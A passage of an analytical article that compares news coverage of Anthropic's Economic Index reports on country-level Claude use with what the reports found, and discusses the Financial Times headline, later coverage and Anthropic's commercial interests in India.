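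| Rich countries use AI more | The Asia Business Daily | People in rich countries used Claude.ai more |
| The country findings cover business customers | Gizmodo, The Hans India | The country figures came only from Claude.ai's free, Pro and Max plans |
| People in poorer countries depend on free versions of Claude | The Hans India | Ability to pay was one possible reason for differences in use |
| Better-educated users gain more | The Asia Business Daily, The Hans India | Estimated speed-ups were larger for prompts that take more schooling to understand |
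| About half of jobs could use AI for a quarter of their tasks | The Asia Business Daily, The Hans India | 49% of jobs had already shown that much use |
| AI could add 1–2 points a year to US productivity growth | The Asia Business Daily, The Hans India | 1.0–1.8 points in the main estimates |

The last claim is a fair summary. The one before it presents a measurement as a forecast, which makes AI use look less advanced than Anthropic found. The other claims affect how readers understand the gap between countries.

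#### The missing half of a sentence

Anthropic wrote that the gaps were stable, with no evidence that low-use countries were catching up "or that high-use countries are pulling away". An outlet that quotes only the part about catching up is accurate, but its readers will probably conclude that poorer countries are falling further behind. The Hans India drew that conclusion itself, writing that the lack of catching up was "raising concerns about a widening global gap".

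Gizmodo's quotation also differs from Anthropic's text. It reads "no evidence yet that lower-income countries are catching up", but Anthropic wrote "low-use countries" and did not include "yet". Adding "yet" suggests that Anthropic expected these countries to catch up later, but Anthropic made no such forecast.

#### Higher use and faster growth

Gizmodo reported that richer countries were adopting AI at a "significantly faster rate", and The Hans India used the phrase "far faster". One country can use AI much more than another without its use growing faster. For example, if yearly Claude conversations per person rise from 20 to 30 in one country and from 2 to 3 in another, use has grown by 50% in both.

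The claim is true if growth is measured from Claude's launch, because every country started from zero and the countries with the highest use now must have added the most. But readers will probably take "faster" to describe the present, and Anthropic had just found no sign of that between August and November. Strauss calculated that use was growing only slightly faster in the richest third of countries than in the poorest third. The February sample showed use becoming a little more concentrated, but Anthropic published it two months after these articles.

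#### Claude and AI

Reporters wrote "AI" when they meant Claude, but they are hard to blame because Anthropic did the same in its own summary of the report. The distinction matters more for the size of the gap between countries than for its direction. Microsoft's estimates of how many people use AI show a much smaller gap.

Substituting "AI" for "Claude" also distorts rankings. A later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is headlined *India Ranks No. 2 in AI Usage*, but India ranked second in total use of Claude, not of AI. The body of the article corrects this and notes India's low rank in use per person.

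#### The business sample

Anthropic analysed two samples for the January report, a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records of API traffic. The Hans India described them together as "more than one million" interactions by free users, subscribers and enterprise clients. It reported that high-income countries were integrating AI into "daily work and business operations".

That may well be true, but Anthropic's country data can't show it because they exclude API use. A reader could easily think Anthropic had compared how German and Kenyan companies use Claude.

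Gizmodo kept the samples separate but described the second as conversations with the "Enterprise version" of Claude. Each record in that sample was a single request and its reply, usually from a firm's software. Anthropic probably contributed to the confusion by calling the sample "enterprise data".

#### Possible explanations reported as findings

The Hans India wrote that users in lower-income countries "depend heavily on free versions of Claude". Anthropic did not publish how many people in each country pay for Claude, and it offered ability to pay as only one possible explanation for why coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries.

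The claim about education has a similar problem, because Anthropic rated the reading level of prompts, not the schooling of users. But Anthropic encouraged the mistake by writing that its data measured differences in performance "by user education".

### Was the Financial Times headline fair?

Strauss published his objection on 21 January in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, the post in which he also re-analysed the link between income and use. He wrote that Anthropic's report "doesn't really support such a claim". He thought the headline relied mostly on McCrory's quote, which he called "altogether reasonable" as a comment on future risks.

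The Financial Times had also reproduced a chart showing that people in poorer countries use Claude more for homework and people in richer ones use it more for personal purposes. Strauss couldn't see how this was connected to growing inequality between countries. Anthropic links the two in its concluding remarks, writing that differences in use raise questions about international economic gaps, but it doesn't explain how using Claude more for homework would make a country like Indonesia relatively poorer.

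Strauss told the Financial Times that the headline had little support. He wrote that the newspaper then contacted him, "to the FT's credit", but he did not say what resulted.

He is right that the January data don't show that inequality will grow. Anthropic's January report doesn't mention living standards and uses the word "inequality" only once, in a sentence about users' education.

The headline attributed a warning to Anthropic, and the company's head of economics, McCrory, had given one while discussing his team's research the week it came out. The newspaper got the connection between Claude use and living standards from him.

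Anthropic had also made the connection in writing, in a conditional warning published in September 2025. The Financial Times headline would have been a fair summary of that warning. Strauss doesn't mention the warning in either of his critiques, which makes the headline look less well founded than it was.

The September warning had already made the news. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) covered the gap between countries and the risk that AI would repeat patterns from earlier technologies. It also reported that the researchers thought it was too early to predict what differences in use would mean for long-term job losses. The headline described only what Anthropic had measured, not the possible consequences.

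The Financial Times accurately reported that Anthropic had issued a warning, but its headline didn't make clear that the warning came from an interview and not from a new result. A longer, duller headline, such as "AI could widen gaps between countries if early adopters gain most, Anthropic economist says", would have been harder to misread.

### Coverage of the March report

Some later coverage was clearer. In March 2026, Business Today put "Claude usage" in its headline about India's low ranking and explained that the score compared India with a global average of 1.

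Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was less accurate. It reported in March that inequality in use had "persisted" in the 20 higher-income countries with the most Claude use. Anthropic had compared those countries with all the others, not with one another, and found that their share had risen slightly, so "persisted" also made the gap sound more stable than it was. Several outlets had made the opposite mistake in January, when they described a stable gap as if it were growing.

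Most of the Axios article was about people within the United States. Anthropic had found that experienced users have more successful conversations, which the article described as "a skills gap hardening into a class gap in real time". McCrory told Axios that the effect gets stronger the longer people use Claude. But Anthropic had not recorded its users' income or social class, and it couldn't tell whether practice explained the experienced users' success.

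### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells AI, and it warns that poorer countries are using too little of it. A government that takes the warning seriously might well respond by buying more AI, and some of that money could go to Anthropic.

The timing in India shows how closely the research and the business are connected. On 16 January, the day after the report came out, Anthropic named Irina Ghose as its managing director for India. She had spent 24 years at Microsoft, according to The Star's *Anthropic appoints Microsoft veteran Irina Ghose as India MD* (2026), a Reuters report. In its announcement, Anthropic cited the new Economic Index to show that Indians use Claude heavily for technical work. It described India as the second-largest market for Claude.ai but didn't mention the country's very low use per person.

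Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February and announced that its annualised revenue in India had doubled since October. Its customers there included Air India, and the IT services firm Cognizant was giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide. In a brief based on the January data, Anthropic wrote that India's concentrated use pointed to "significant opportunities to expand access", so a low score presented in one document as a sign of global inequality can also be a sales opportunity for the company.

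Some of this expansion could narrow the gap in use. Anthropic has been collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, because its models work better in English. It is also providing the AI for a practice-exam tool that Pratham, an Indian education charity, was testing with 1,500 students in 20 schools. Both projects could help people who currently get little out of AI and bring Anthropic more users.

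Anthropic probably did not write the report only to promote its product. In January, it lowered its main estimate of AI's effect on American productivity by at least a third after allowing for failed tasks. It also published the data that Strauss used to criticise it, and wrote that wider access would not be enough without better skills.

Anthropic's own interest may matter more for an assumption behind the warning than for the figures. The warning makes sense only if AI brings large economic gains, because a country that makes little use of Claude won't lose much if the gains are small. Anthropic clearly benefits if people believe the gains will be large, and a warning about missing out can spread that belief even among people who worry about inequality.

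News outlets also presented Microsoft's findings as support. The Asia Business Daily noted that Microsoft had issued a similar warning on 12 January, and that its president, Brad Smith, thought economic disparities were likely to become entrenched unless the gap in AI use was addressed. Microsoft's data are independent of Anthropic's, so they help confirm that AI use is uneven. They are weaker support for the claim about incomes, because Microsoft didn't measure that either and it sells AI. But the UN Development Programme, which doesn't sell AI, had given much the same warning in December.
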